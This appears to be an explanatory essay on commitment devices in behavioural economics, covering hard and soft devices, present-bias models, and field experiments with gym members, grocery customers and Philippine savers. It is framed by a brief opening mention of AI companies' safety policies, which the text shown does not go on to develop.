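# Hard and soft commitment devices: which ones hold, and what this implies for AI labs

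## What is a commitment device, and what makes one hard or soft?

A commitment device is an arrangement a person makes to keep to their own plan by penalising or ruling out certain future choices. Examples include cutting up a credit card and staking money on giving up cigarettes. Economists have modelled the demand for such arrangements since the 1950s, and more recently have tested them with bank customers, smokers, data-entry workers and gym members. Organisations also make promises about their own future conduct. AI companies, for example, publish safety policies about what they will build or release, but a company may later want to do what its policy forbids.

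In ordinary economic reasoning, nobody has a motive to give up an option, since people can ignore the ones they do not want. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, the economist Schelling (1982) described the exception and gave the example of a hotel guest who asks for a room without a television because they expect to want to watch the late film.

### The definition and its two conditions

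*Commitment Contracts*, a review by Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009), gives a widely used definition of a commitment device as an arrangement in which a person restricts their own future choices by making some of them more expensive, "perhaps infinitely expensive". The arrangement must also meet two conditions. First, its main aim must be to help the person carry out a plan for their own behaviour, where the risk of failure comes from the person and not from prices or other people. Second, it must have no strategic purpose towards others.

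The first condition excludes most advance purchases, such as concert tickets or plane seats. It also makes the classification depend heavily on motive. One shopper may buy in bulk to save trips to the shop, another may buy a long gym membership to push themselves to go, and a third may buy one chocolate bar instead of a big box to avoid eating the rest. Researchers cannot tell from the receipts which of these purchases are commitment devices. Bryan and colleagues accept this and conclude that researchers have to examine motives as well as choices. Schilbach's lecture slides, *Psychology and Economics* (2020), which cite the review's later published version, give a test closer to something an experimenter could run. Under this test, the person would pay a little now to make the later choices costlier, even if the payment bought nothing else.

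Rules that someone else imposes are not commitment devices either, however useful they are, because the people they bind did not choose them. Laibson (2018), in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, lists laptop bans, attendance requirements and pop quizzes among the ways universities constrain students, and adds that most students do not welcome them.

The second condition excludes threats and bargaining moves. The doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove* ties its owners' hands, but it doesn't count because they built it to deter an enemy. An opera season ticket doesn't count either if the buyer wants it in order to keep a husband away from football. Political promises are harder to classify. The social theorist Jon Elster once treated constitutions as a society's way of binding itself. In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he moved towards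 the historian Jens Arup Seip's view that political actors only ever want to tie other people's hands, never their own. Elster found this too stark but nearer the truth than his old position. A company's public pledge raises the same doubt. Customers, rivals and regulators all read it, and to the extent that the company wrote it to influence them, it is not a commitment device in the strict sense.

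### The range from hard to soft

Bryan and colleagues call a device hard if it carries harsh penalties for failure or rewards for success, and soft if it has no large economic consequences. They treat the difference as a matter of degree, ranging from a penalty so high that deviating is no longer an option to one that is small and purely psychological. Their example of a hard commitment is a savings account on which the saver forfeits interest after missing a monthly instalment. Their example of a soft one is a separate account labelled "Hawaiian Vacation", which the saver can empty at any time without losing money, though perhaps with some loss of self-respect.

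Most writers call a device hard if its penalty is financial and soft if its penalty is emotional. A brief from the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA) makes this distinction and describes the soft penalty as letting down oneself or one's community. Damage to reputation is harder to classify. A person who breaks a promise to friends suffers embarrassment, but a firm that breaks a public promise may also lose business, which is a material loss even though no contract specifies it.

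Some economists use "hard" and "soft" differently. For the experiment in *Time-Inconsistency and Saving*, Jones and Mahajan (2015) offered low-income tax filers in New York a cash reward if their decision about saving a tax refund matched what they had said months earlier. They called this a "soft commitment" because the filer could still choose either way. Bryan and colleagues classify devices by whether the consequence is economic or psychological, so a cash reward of any size belongs towards the hard end of their scale. Jones and Mahajan note this difference. Anyone comparing results on "soft" devices needs to check whether "soft" means that the consequence is psychological or that the choice remains open.

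### Penalties, removal and delegation

A device can be hard because it carries a penalty. The person can still give in but loses something by doing so, as with a bet on losing weight. A penalty works only if it outweighs the temptation, so a sum that stops one person may not stop another.

Removing an option doesn't require setting the right penalty for choosing it. A Philippine bank, for example, offered accounts that customers could not withdraw from until they reached a date or savings total they had chosen. Delaying access to an option is a weaker commitment than removing it. Schelling (1984), in *Self-Command in Practice, in Policy, and in a Theory of Rational Choice*, recommended a rule under which a person must give notice before any relapse and may withdraw that notice. The person can still relapse after the notice period, but the craving may have passed by then.

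Delegation means handing a decision to another person or body so that one cannot later make it oneself. In *Egonomics, or the art of self-management*, Schelling mentions the trustworthy friend who polices one's calories or cigarettes. In the 1982 lectures he imagined a legal version, a guardian with authority over a person's bank account and car keys. Unlike a lock or a fine, a guardian can take account of circumstances, but the person then depends on the guardian's judgement and willingness to say no.

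Someone can usually release the person from any of these arrangements, and how hard the arrangement is depends on who that is and what the person must give up to be released. Schelling began from the rule in contract law that nobody can make a binding contract with themselves. Whoever receives a promise can waive it, so a person who promises themselves never to smoke can cancel the promise when they reach for the packet. Bringing in a second party is legally easy. That party must get something in return, but Bryan and colleagues note that something as small as a peppercorn is enough. However, the second party can also waive the promise.

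Schelling's example is a residential weight-loss camp. A guest can agree that the camp earns no fee unless it keeps them there, but if the guest demands to leave, the camp is not allowed to hold them, and the guest cannot sue it afterwards for giving in. The army can hold a recruit who wants to leave, because it has its own interest in keeping them and the law protects that interest. Bets are in between. With a close friend, the real stake is respect, since the friend is unlikely to insist on the cash. With anyone else, a large bet is probably unenforceable unless both sides have already handed the money to a third party.

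Enforcement also needs somebody who cares whether the person complies. A lender will chase a debt without prompting from the state, but nobody will check on a vow to do twenty push-ups before breakfast. Schelling considered paying informers to report lapses, but saw it as a drawback that this would turn a private promise into something like criminal law.

### Present bias, and what people believe about it

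The usual explanation of why anyone needs such help is present bias, an extra weight that people give to the present. In the standard formula, a person at time t values the satisfactions u of this and later periods as

U(t) = u(t) + β[δu(t+1) + δ²u(t+2) + δ³u(t+3) + …]

The factor δ is ordinary discounting. It shrinks a payoff a little more for each period of waiting, and over short periods it is close to 1. The factor β multiplies every future payoff by the same amount, and a person with a β below 1 is present-biased. Suppose δ is 1 and β is one half. On Monday, the person gives Tuesday and Wednesday each half the weight of Monday, so they will trade evenly between the two. On Tuesday, Tuesday counts in full and Wednesday still counts half, so they now want twice as much on Wednesday for anything they give up on Tuesday, even though they have learned nothing new.

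Laibson illustrates the consequence with a worker who chooses an effort level e. Effort has an immediate cost of e²/2 and brings a reward of e one period later. When the worker plans a period ahead, both the cost and the reward lie in the future, so β multiplies both. The worker maximises β(−e²/2 + e) by choosing e = 1, whatever β is. When the time comes to work, the cost is immediate, so β multiplies only the reward. The worker then maximises −e²/2 + βe by choosing e = β. If β is one half, the worker plans an effort of 1 but exerts only 0.5.

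The same example shows how large a penalty would keep the worker to the plan. At the moment of work, cutting effort to β is worth (1 − β)²/2 more to the worker than carrying out the plan. With β at one half, that is 0.125, so an immediate fine must be larger than 0.125. A fine due one period later must be larger than 0.25, because present bias also halves the weight the worker gives to future penalties.

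Measured values of β vary widely. According to *Task completion without commitment*, most experiments that use snacks or real work find present bias on average, but the bias is less pronounced for money. Laibson reports that Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger estimated a β of about 0.93 in a work experiment. Jones and Mahajan found a far stronger bias among their tax filers, with an estimated β of 0.34 over eight months. However, many participants had dropped out, and after allowing for this, Jones and Mahajan could not rule out a β of 1.

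Whether people seek a commitment device depends less on their actual β than on β̂, the value of β they expect to have in the future.

- A sophisticated person has β̂ equal to β. They are fully aware of their future present bias and know that tomorrow's effort will fall short.
- A naive person has β̂ equal to 1. They expect to carry out every plan, and so see no reason to bind themselves.
- A partially naive person has β̂ somewhere between β and 1. They see the problem coming and underestimate it.

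Partial naivety can make a commitment device worse than no device at all. Suppose the worker whose β is 0.5 believes it is 0.8. The worker then expects any immediate fine above 0.02 to be enough. The worker signs up for a fine of 0.03, but slacks off anyway and pays it. Schilbach warns that naivety may lead people to turn down a device that would help them or accept one that does not.

Some evidence suggests that people see present bias more clearly in others than in themselves. In an online work experiment by Fedyk, summarised by Laibson, participants had an average β of 0.82, where 1 means no present bias. They put other people's β at 0.87, which is nearly right, and their own at 1.03.

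One alternative to the β-δ formula, which Bryan and colleagues discuss alongside it, is a model by the economists Gul and Pesendorfer in which resisting temptation itself makes a person worse off. The difference matters when choosing between penalizing an option and removing it. Suppose a diner will order fish whether or not steak is on the menu. Under the β-δ formula the steak makes no difference to the diner, but in Gul and Pesendorfer's model it can make the meal less enjoyable. A fine for ordering steak might therefore get the diner to order fish but leave them struggling with temptation, which taking steak off the menu would prevent. Neither model satisfactorily explains soft commitments such as a label on a savings account, which changes no payoff. Bryan and colleagues say that theory has not caught up with how common such devices seem to be.

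### Four senses in which a device can hold

"Does it hold?" can mean several things, and a device may do well on one measure and badly on another.

- Take-up is the share of people offered a device who accept it.
- Follow-through is the share of those who accepted it who then do what it requires.
- Staying in force means that the terms last as long as they were meant to, without anyone waiving, cancelling or rewriting them.
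- Achieving the purpose means that the person gets what the device was for, such as more savings or a life without cigarettes.

A commitment device can carry a severe penalty and still fail to stay in force. Antabuse causes a highly unpleasant reaction to alcohol for as long as it is in the body, but patients can stop taking it. Bryan and colleagues cite field studies in which often fewer than 20% of patients stayed on the treatment. They also describe Save More Tomorrow, an American workplace scheme in which employees agree in advance to put part of each future pay rise into their pension. Employees can leave by filling in a form, yet at one firm over 85% of participants were still in the scheme at their fourth pay rise. This shows that people don't always use an easy exit, but it doesn't test hard devices against soft ones, because pension savers and people with a drinking problem differ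 in too many ways.

A person can also follow through on a commitment without achieving its purpose. In a Philippine trial called CARES, smokers put money into an account and lost it unless they passed a urine test for nicotine after six months. The contract required only that they pass this test, but its purpose was to get them to stop smoking for good, so the researchers tested people again at twelve months, when no money was at stake. A person may even follow through on a plan that was a mistake from the start, like a runner who has bet heavily on finishing a race and keeps going after realizing that the pain is not worth it.

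The measured effect of a commitment device depends on whether we count everyone who was offered it or only those who accepted. Suppose a clinic offers a contract to 100 smokers, 10 accept, and 5 of those quit because of it. The contract raised quitting by 50 percentage points among those who accepted, but by only 5 points among everyone offered it. Economists call the second figure the intent-to-treat effect. A harsher contract might raise the first figure but deter so many people from accepting that the second falls. Bryan and colleagues left open how best to balance severity and demand.

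## Why do people with self-control problems often refuse to be bound?

When researchers offer people a commitment device, usually only a minority accept, and few will pay for one. Such devices are also rare outside experiments. In *Why Don't Present-Biased Agents Make Commitments?*, Laibson (2015) pointed out that markets have produced very few without the help of behavioural economists or their students. For example, two economists and one of their MBA students founded the commitment website stickK. In his 2018 lecture, Laibson gave a short list of devices that economists had not designed, including software that blocks websites and alarm clocks that jump off the nightstand.

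According to the theory of present bias, people who know about their bias have a reason to want commitment devices, so it is puzzling that people with self-control problems often refuse them. Perhaps most don't know they are biased, but Laibson's calculations show that even people who understand their bias perfectly would refuse many devices, because being bound has drawbacks of its own.

### A task and a deadline

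Laibson's model concerns a single task, such as filling in the forms to join a workplace pension. The person can do it on any day, and it takes one day's effort.

1. Each morning, the person learns how much effort the task would cost that day. The cost varies because some days are busier than others, and the person can't predict it.
2. The person then either does the task or leaves it. Each day they leave it, they lose a fixed sum, L.
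3. On the day before all this starts, the person can bind themselves to a deadline.

In this model, only the earliest deadline is worth considering, so the person chooses between binding themselves to act on day one and leaving every day open.

Without a deadline, the person acts on the first day when the effort cost is no higher than a cut-off, c*:

c* = β(L + V)

Here V is the average total burden, in effort and daily losses, of a task that is still undone the next morning. L + V is therefore the full burden of waiting. Because that burden falls in the future, the person multiplies it by β. A lower β makes waiting look less burdensome, so the person holds out for an easier day than they should.

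With a deadline, the person has to do the task on day one, however high the effort cost is that day. They want the deadline if the average effort cost is lower than V. Both costs are still in the future when they choose, so β doesn't affect the comparison directly. Their choice depends on how much they expect to put the task off, because expecting more delay raises V and makes a deadline worth more.

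Laibson sets the average effort cost at $20, roughly an hour's wage, and β at 0.7. In his main example, the loss is $5 a day, or $1,825 a year. A household earning about $60,800 would lose that much by not joining a pension plan in which the employer adds 50 cents to every dollar saved, up to 6% of pay.

### Partial naivety

The effect of naivety is easiest to see if the effort cost is exactly $20 every day. Doing the task tomorrow costs $25, including the $5 loss, but with a β of 0.7 this feels like 0.7 × 25 = $17.50. That is less than the $20 cost of doing it today, so the person puts it off.

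Suppose the person is partially naive and believes that their β will be 0.85. They expect that tomorrow they will compare $20 with 0.85 × $25 = $21.25 and do the task, so they see no point in a deadline. The next day their β is still 0.7, so they put the task off again, expecting to do it the day after. After 30 days they have lost $150 without ever seeing a reason to set a deadline.

A sophisticated person with the same β of 0.7 does much better. They know they may put the task off tomorrow too. Waiting two days would cost $30 in total, which feels like $21 (0.7 × $30), so they would rather do the task now for $20. They never wait more than one day. They would accept a free deadline, but it could save them at most $5.

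The partially naive person might accept a deadline if delay were cheaper. At a daily loss of $3, they expect that tomorrow they will compare $20 for doing the task with 0.85 × $23 = $19.55 for waiting another day. They therefore expect to put the task off, and a deadline looks useful. They expect to act promptly whenever the daily loss is above $3.53, but they only do so when it is above $8.57. When the loss is between these two figures, they put the task off indefinitely and refuse the deadline that would stop the delay.

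The worker in Laibson's lecture, who chooses how hard to work, would accept a free commitment device if they expected even a slight present bias. But a single task is either done or not done, so a person can expect some present bias and still predict that they will do it on time.

### Uncertain costs

Now suppose that the effort cost is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $40. The average is still $20, the daily loss is $5, and the person knows that their β is 0.7. With a deadline, they have to do the task on day one even if the effort cost is very high that day, so their average effort cost is $20.

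In Laibson's equations, a person without a deadline waits for a day when the task costs less than a cut-off of about $14.70. On average, the effort costs them about $7.35 and the delay about $8.65, for a total of about $16. A deadline would add another $4, so they are right to refuse it. Someone with no present bias would use a cut-off of $20 and pay $15 in total, so present bias costs this person about $1.

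A better deadline would make an exception for busy days. Laibson rules this out because only the person knows how busy they are, so nobody else could enforce the exception.

With costs this uncertain, a sophisticated person wants a free deadline only if the daily loss is between about $10.80 and $37.10. Below that range, flexibility is worth more than the deadline, and above it, the person will act on day one anyway. Someone who believes their β is 0.85 wants the deadline only if the loss is between about $14.80 and $27.10, and someone who expects no present bias never wants it.

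### A small price

So far the deadline has been free. In practice, someone has to set up the contract and arrange for it to be enforced, and a company may charge for the service. Laibson guesses that the total cost is about $5.

That is enough to remove most of the demand, even among sophisticated people. If the effort cost is always $20, they will pay $5 for a deadline only when the daily loss from delay is below about $3.57. Demand survives when the daily loss is small because even a sophisticated person can then drift for longer, so the total loss can be larger. At $1 a day, for example, they could wait eight days before acting looked better than waiting longer.

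There is also some demand for commitment at the other extreme, where effort costs are very uncertain, but the uncertainty required is implausible. The cost would have to range at least $160 either side of its $20 average, so that on some days the person would gain $140 from doing the task. For someone who believes their β is 0.85, the range would have to be more than $828 either side. If the effort cost is nearly certain, a price of $3.53 is enough to make this person refuse commitment, whatever the daily loss.

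Experiments also suggest that price matters. In the work experiment by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, many participants accepted commitment when it was free but not when they had to pay for it. In Schilbach's study of drinkers in India, however, some participants did give up money for commitment.

Laibson notes that other plausible numbers would make the deadline attractive, and that people may adopt commitment devices that are free or nearly free. His example is a task with a modest daily loss, and the benefits of commitment could be much larger for someone trying to give up an addictive drug.

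People who refuse a stand-alone commitment device may also accept similar restrictions as part of something else, such as a job. Employers set intermediate deadlines and demand progress reports, but they don't advertise these to recruits. Laibson suggests that workers choose employers whose staff have done well, and accept the rules that come with the job. A worker could therefore benefit from these restrictions without having wanted them.

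### Who accepts a contract?

In many experiments, a large share of people accept a device that can only cost them money, which should be rare if Laibson is right. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2021) investigated why by studying 1,248 members of a gym in a large city in the American Midwest. The members answered questions online, and the researchers then counted their visits over four weeks from the gym's entry records.

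The researchers asked members to choose between a guaranteed $80 and $80 that they would receive only if they made a minimum number of gym visits. The second option could never pay more than the first, so the only reason to choose it was the pressure to exercise. When the minimum was 8 visits, 64% chose it, compared with 49% for 12 visits and 32% for 16.

The contracts changed behaviour. In the last round of the experiment, the researchers gave the 12-visit contract to a random group of members, including some who had said they didn't want it. The contract added about 3.5 visits for those who had wanted it and about 4 for those who had not. Of those who had wanted it, 65% reached the target, compared with 22% of similar members without the contract.

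Results like these don't necessarily show that many people understand their self-control problems and know how to deal with them. To test this, Carrera and colleagues also offered the opposite contract, which paid $80 only if the member stayed below the same number of visits. Between 27% and 34% accepted, depending on the target. Nearly half of those who accepted a contract to go more also accepted the contract to go less, with the same target, so they can't have wanted both as a way of controlling their own behaviour.

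Misreading does not seem to explain this. Few members failed the attention checks, and excluding those who did lowered take-up of the "go less" contracts only from 31% to 30%. Members who expected to go often also knew that this would help them under a "go more" contract and hurt them under a "go less" one. Those who expected to go well over the limit were almost as likely as other members to accept a "go less" contract, so members were not only accepting contracts they expected to meet without trying.

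Carrera and colleagues think that many people misjudge what such a contract is worth to them. Some may also like saying yes, or assume that researchers would only offer something useful. Random mistakes can greatly increase the take-up of a contract that few people want. If 5% of people want it and everyone has a 10% chance of choosing wrongly, 14% will accept it, most of whom don't want it. Members who accepted one type of contract were also more likely to accept the other, as we would expect if some people are more prone to such mistakes.

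### What members believed, and what signing cost them

The researchers measured members' beliefs separately from their contract choices. On average, members predicted that they would make 11.5 visits over the four weeks if nobody paid them to go, but those who received no incentive made 7.2. For a payment of $7 a visit, the average prediction was 17.7 visits, and members who received that payment made 13.3.

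However, members were not completely naive. The researchers asked members how much they would pay for a scheme that gave them $1 per visit. On average, members expected to earn $12.92 from it but valued it at $18.30. They seem to have been willing to pay extra for the push to exercise, which makes sense only if they expected to go less than they wanted to. Some of this premium may have come from a general liking for incentive schemes, but a smaller premium remained when the researchers left out the $1 scheme.

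Carrera and colleagues estimated an average β of 0.55 from members' predictions, valuations and actual visits. Members behaved as if they believed it was 0.84, so they were aware of a little over a third of their present bias.

On average, the contracts made the people who accepted them worse off, even after counting the benefits of extra exercise. The estimated net loss was $7.91 for the 8-visit contract, $18.69 for the 12-visit contract and $10.51 for the 16-visit contract. The main problem was that many people missed the target and lost the whole $80. The 12-visit contract had a 35% failure rate, so the average loss was $28 before counting any benefits. People also put off their visits and then had to fit them in near the end of the four weeks, even at inconvenient times.

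The loss estimates depend on Carrera and colleagues' model and on the choice to judge people by their long-run preferences, with no extra weight on the present. That choice is common in economics but disputed. The researchers also tested only one kind of contract, with money they supplied. People might think harder about a contract that put their own savings at risk, and a contract with a better-chosen target might do less harm.

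### Why awareness lowered take-up

If people refuse contracts because they are naive, making them less naive should raise take-up. Carrera and colleagues tested this by giving some members information about their own behaviour before they chose.

In the first round, seeing a graph of their visits over the past 20 weeks did not change these members' predictions. In later rounds, the researchers also asked them to estimate their average weekly visits from the graph, and told them that earlier participants had overestimated their future attendance by about one visit a week. This lowered members' perceived β from 0.86 to 0.78, while their estimated true β stayed at 0.54. They now recognised about half of their present bias, up from 30%.

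Members who received the information were also less likely to accept a contract to exercise more. Their take-up rate was 8 percentage points below the 52% among members who had not received it.

A contract with a penalty helps only if the person expects to meet its terms. If the penalty is $80, someone who thinks they have a 90% chance of reaching the target expects to lose $8 on average. If they learn that their chance is really 65%, the expected loss rises to $28. Knowing more about their bias gives them a stronger reason to want help but makes them less confident that this contract will provide it.

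Present bias also weakens the contract itself, as it weakens any delayed penalty. The researchers paid the $80 only after the four weeks ended, so people who expect to be more present-biased should expect the money to motivate them less. A larger penalty would motivate them more, but it would also cost them more whenever they still failed.

Uncertainty makes this worse, because on some days going to the gym isn't worth it. Carrera and colleagues consider a case where the cost of a visit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the cost exceeds the benefit at least 20% of the time, nobody who believes their β is 0.8 or higher should want a penalty of any size. The researchers also prove that, in general, when uncertainty is high enough to make penalties unattractive, people who expect a stronger present bias find them even less attractive.

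This result applies to contracts that people can fail. A device that removed the temptation completely would not become less reliable as people learned more about their bias, although it would still reduce their flexibility.

### Take-up in other experiments

Carrera and colleagues also collected take-up rates from 33 studies of commitment contracts that cost nothing to accept. For contracts with a penalty, the rates ranged from 11% in CARES, the Philippine smoking trial, to 73% in a study where students could set their own deadlines and would lose marks for missing them. Average take-up depended heavily on whose money was at risk.

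| What people put at stake | Average take-up, penalty contracts | Average take-up, contracts removing an option |
|---|---|---|
| Their own money | 22% | 42% |
| Money or goods from the researchers | 47% | 63% |
| Something else, such as marks | 42% | 43% |
| All studies | 37% | 45% |

People were about half as likely to accept a penalty contract when their own money was at stake. This fits Laibson's argument that the costs of commitment put people off, but it could also mean that people choose more carefully when they have more to lose. The studies involved different people and different goals, so we can't tell from the averages which explanation is right. The comparison between penalties and removing an option, where take-up ranged from under 10% to 93%, has the same problem.

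Take-up rates are also a poor guide to whether the people who accept commitment are the ones with self-control problems. In the experiment by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 59% of participants accepted commitment, but the researchers had classified only 33% as present-biased. Present-biased participants were more likely to accept, but differences in present bias explained only about 5% of the variation in acceptance. Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan found a positive link between present bias and acceptance among data-entry workers, but it appeared only after the workers had tried the contracts repeatedly, perhaps because they had learned which ones were useful.

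Other studies found weak or negative links. In an early savings experiment by Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, women who seemed present-biased in choices about money were more likely to accept a commitment account. The researchers found no such link among men, or when they measured women's present bias with choices about food. In a later savings experiment, *When Commitment Fails*, John found that people often chose the wrong contract.

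### When people with bigger problems refuse

Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2020), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, found a clear negative link between self-control problems and willingness to be bound. They delivered free groceries to 389 customers of shops in low-income areas of Chicago and Los Angeles. The customers did not know they were in an experiment. Each chose $10 worth of food a week in advance from a list of 20 items, half of them fruit and vegetables and half sweets and salty snacks. When the delivery arrived, the driver unexpectedly offered to swap up to four items.

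Before customers had any chance to commit, 46% of them made at least one swap. Among orders where swaps changed the amount of fruit and vegetables, 86% ended up with less. If people had changed their minds at random, the swaps would have gone in both directions about equally.

For a later delivery, customers could choose in advance whether the driver should offer swaps again. Overall, 53% chose to stick to their order. The share was 60% among customers who had not swapped anything before and 44% among those who had. The pattern appeared in both cities, although take-up was far higher in Los Angeles (78%) than in Chicago (33%). Part of that difference may be because the researchers asked the Los Angeles customers right after they ordered and the Chicago customers a few days before delivery.

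Sadoff and colleagues conclude that people with the biggest self-control problems may be the least aware of them. Most people who gave up the chance to swap would not have swapped anyway, so offering commitment had no detectable effect on what people ended up with.

However, some customers may have refused because they were happy with their earlier swaps. A person who orders carrots and then swaps them for crisps may regret the crisps, or may think that ordering the carrots was the mistake. To tell which, Sadoff and colleagues used the foods that customers never swapped to estimate what each person consistently liked. By this measure, swapping made about half of the swappers worse off. The others may have had good reason to keep the option.

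### Is refusal a sign of naivety?

Refusing a commitment device is weak evidence of naivety, because sophisticated people may refuse one too. In Laibson's model, a partially naive person refuses a deadline because they wrongly expect to act tomorrow. A sophisticated person with an unpredictable schedule may refuse the same deadline because it would harm them more than procrastinating does.

The grocery experiment fits the idea that naivety leads people to refuse, since the people who changed their minds most were the least likely to bind themselves. But in the gym experiment, people refused more often when they learned about their bias. A grocery customer who gave up swaps was certain to receive the original order, whereas a gym member who signed a contract could still fail and lose $80. People who know they are present-biased therefore have good reason to accept a device that is sure to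 work, but may also have good reason to refuse one that could fail.

Accepting a device does not show that someone is sophisticated either. Gym members who accepted the 12-visit contract had an estimated β of 0.50 and behaved as if they believed it was 0.81, so they were about as naive as members in general. Members who were most overoptimistic about their attendance were more likely to accept. People may also bind themselves for other reasons. In the laboratory study *Conquering the inner couch potato*, participants often committed in advance to a larger reward that required effort or waiting. Their choices suggested they did this mainly to increase their motivation, rather than because they expected their willpower to fail.

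Partial naivety therefore seems common among both those who accept and those who refuse. A better way to identify it is to ask people what they expect to do and then check what they do, although *Task completion without commitment* notes that experiments have produced little evidence on these expectations. A gym member who turns down a contract, predicts 12 visits and makes 7 has misjudged themselves. Someone who correctly predicted 7 may understand their habits well and have decided that the contract wasn't worth the risk.

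## Do locked savings accounts hold?

The bank refuses to pay out a locked savings account before the chosen date or target, so the account looks safer than a contract that people might fail. In two Philippine experiments, the locks stayed in force, but most of the accounts never held much money because the locks restricted withdrawals without requiring deposits.

### The Green Bank experiment

*Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) tested a locked savings account called SEED with the Green Bank of Caraga, a small rural bank on the island of Mindanao. SEED paid 4% a year, the same as the bank's ordinary savings account, so clients earned no extra interest for giving up access to their money.

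Clients chose between two kinds of lock. With a date lock, the bank released the money in a month the client had named, such as the month school fees were due. With an amount lock, it released the money once the balance reached a total the client had set. Clients could not change these terms later. The bank made exceptions only for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, and required proof, such as a hospital bill. In the first six months, nobody asked for an exception.

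Of the 202 clients who opened an account, 140 locked their savings until a set date and 62 until they reached a set amount. An amount lock is stricter, because savers who stop depositing can't get back what they have already paid in. But a saver could get around it by borrowing the missing sum from a friend for five minutes, reaching the target and withdrawing everything. Ashraf and colleagues found no sign that anyone did this.

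The experiment covered 1,777 current and former clients of the bank. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to receive a visit from a marketer, who helped them set a savings goal and then offered them the account. Another quarter received the same visit without the offer, to separate the effect of the account from the effect of the encouragement. The rest, the control group, received no visit.

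Of the 710 clients who received the offer, 28% accepted. After a year, average savings at the bank had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more in the group assigned to the offer than in the control group, equal to about 81% of what clients had at the start. This is an intent-to-treat effect, so it includes clients who declined the offer.

The size of the gain is uncertain. It was statistically significant only at the 10% level, and the 288-peso difference from the group that received only encouragement could be due to chance. A few large balances can distort an average, so Ashraf and colleagues also measured the share of clients whose savings grew by more than 20%. The offer raised this share by 10 percentage points over the control group and by 6 points over the encouragement group, and neither difference is likely to be due to chance. The offer probably increased saving, then, but the lock may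 not explain the whole increase, since clients also chose a purpose for their savings and most bought a locked box to hold small change.

Most of the money came from a minority of clients. A year after the launch, half the accounts still held only the opening deposit of 100 pesos, and only six of the 62 clients with an amount lock had reached their target. Savings in the group assigned to the offer increased by 62 pesos more than in the control group at the median, and by 437 pesos more at the 90th percentile. The offer seems to have made no difference to clients who already used their ordinary accounts regularly.

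### Did the gain last?

The early signs were good. By the end of the first year, the date locks of 110 clients had expired, and all but one of them left their money in the scheme. All six clients who had reached a target amount also stayed, even though some now had enough for a fixed-term deposit with a higher interest rate. Some of the clients with date locks may have stayed out of inertia, since many accounts held only 100 pesos.

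A follow-up by Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), *Household Decision Making and Savings Impacts*, reported that after 32 months the gain had shrunk to 164 pesos, or 33%, and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Only 26 of the 202 clients had spent their savings on the goal they originally named. The follow-up also reported that about a quarter of clients ever made a second deposit, whereas the earlier article reported about half.

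Ashraf and colleagues suggest four possible reasons for the decline:

- The bank did nothing to keep promoting the account, and clients may have needed help to set a new goal.
- Clients, or their relatives, may gradually have found ways to return to their old habits. One woman said that her husband would not let her save because they needed to be able to get at the money.
- Clients may have learned that commitment worked for them and moved to something better, such as a fixed-term deposit. Fixed-term deposits at the Green Bank would have shown up in the figures, but savings elsewhere would not.
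- Clients may have saved more than they really wanted to in the first year. If so, they should have been less likely to regret their spending. In fact, clients in the group assigned to the offer were more likely to say that they regretted spending money and wished they had saved it.

The researchers had data on balances but not withdrawals, so they could not tell which explanation was right. Even if a lock holds, its effect can fade after it expires because savers can choose not to start again.

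### Locking withdrawals or scheduling deposits

John's experiment tested a way to get savers to keep making deposits. She worked with another bank on Mindanao and recruited 913 people from low- and middle-income neighbourhoods near two of its branches. Participants had to be expecting a large expense, such as school fees or house repairs. Nearly all were women, because the survey team looked for whoever managed the household budget.

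Marketers offered every participant an ordinary savings account containing 100 pesos and helped them write a savings plan. A typical plan was to save 2,400 pesos, a little more than a week's household income, in weekly instalments of 150 pesos over four and a half months. About a quarter of the participants formed a control group, whose plans were not binding. Another quarter could choose a withdrawal lock with the same rules as the SEED account. The remaining half could choose an account that committed them to the instalments.

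The instalment account worked as follows:

1. The client chose a penalty, which had to be at least 150 pesos for a savings goal below 2,500 pesos and at least 250 pesos for a larger one.
2. A week after signing, the client paid an opening deposit at least as large as the minimum penalty, so the bank could always collect that much.
3. The client then paid in every week or every two weeks. They could pay early, or fall up to two instalments behind and catch up for a small fee.
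4. If the client fell three instalments behind, the bank closed the account, gave the penalty to charity and returned whatever was left.

Clients could also get their money out early by defaulting, so the account restricted withdrawals less than the lock did. But unlike the lock, it put pressure on clients to keep paying in.

| | Withdrawal lock | Instalment account |
|---|---|---|
| Take-up | 42% | 27% |
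| Average gain in bank savings among people offered the account | 148 pesos | 429 pesos |
| Estimated gain among people who accepted | 303 pesos | 1,392 pesos |
| Clients who paid in again after the opening deposit | 21% | 69% |
| Clients who reached their savings goal | 5 of 92 | 51 of 114 |

John measured savings on the date each person's plan was due to end, and the gains are after penalties. The control group saved an average of 27 pesos. Fewer people accepted the instalment account, but it raised average savings nearly three times as much as the lock did. The lock raised savings by about 33 pesos a month, compared with 34 in the Green Bank experiment.

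Both accounts also made people more likely to buy what they were saving for. However, people offered a lock were 12 percentage points more likely than the control group to borrow for the purchase. Borrowing did not clearly increase among those offered instalments.

The lock may have been more popular partly because it required a smaller opening deposit. It could also protect money from other people. Those who faced heavy demands for money from relatives, friends and neighbours were more likely to accept the lock, but no more likely to accept instalments. The Green Bank experiment also suggests that locks can serve this purpose. *Female Empowerment* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2010) found that offering a locked account gave married women more say in household decisions, especially those who had little say before, and had no such effect for married men. A woman who locks up money to keep it from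 her husband is not using a commitment device in the strict sense.

Clients gained from instalments on average, but 63 of the 114 (55%) defaulted and lost their penalty, usually about a day's wage. For 31 of them, the penalty took everything they had paid in. The lock could also cost clients money. Those who had set a target amount and then stopped depositing could not withdraw their opening deposit, and after two years the bank's dormancy fees would start to use it up.

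Whether the instalment account did more good than harm depends on how much the successful clients gained. Defaulters paid a total of 11,370 pesos in penalties. No one compensated them, but John calculates that the 51 successful clients could have done so in full if reaching their goal brought each of them a net benefit worth at least 223 pesos. That is about 8% of their average savings goal, so the benefits could easily have exceeded the losses.

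### Why people may choose penalties that are too small

Four out of five instalment clients chose the smallest penalty the bank allowed. John argues that many were partially naive and underestimated how much pressure they would need.

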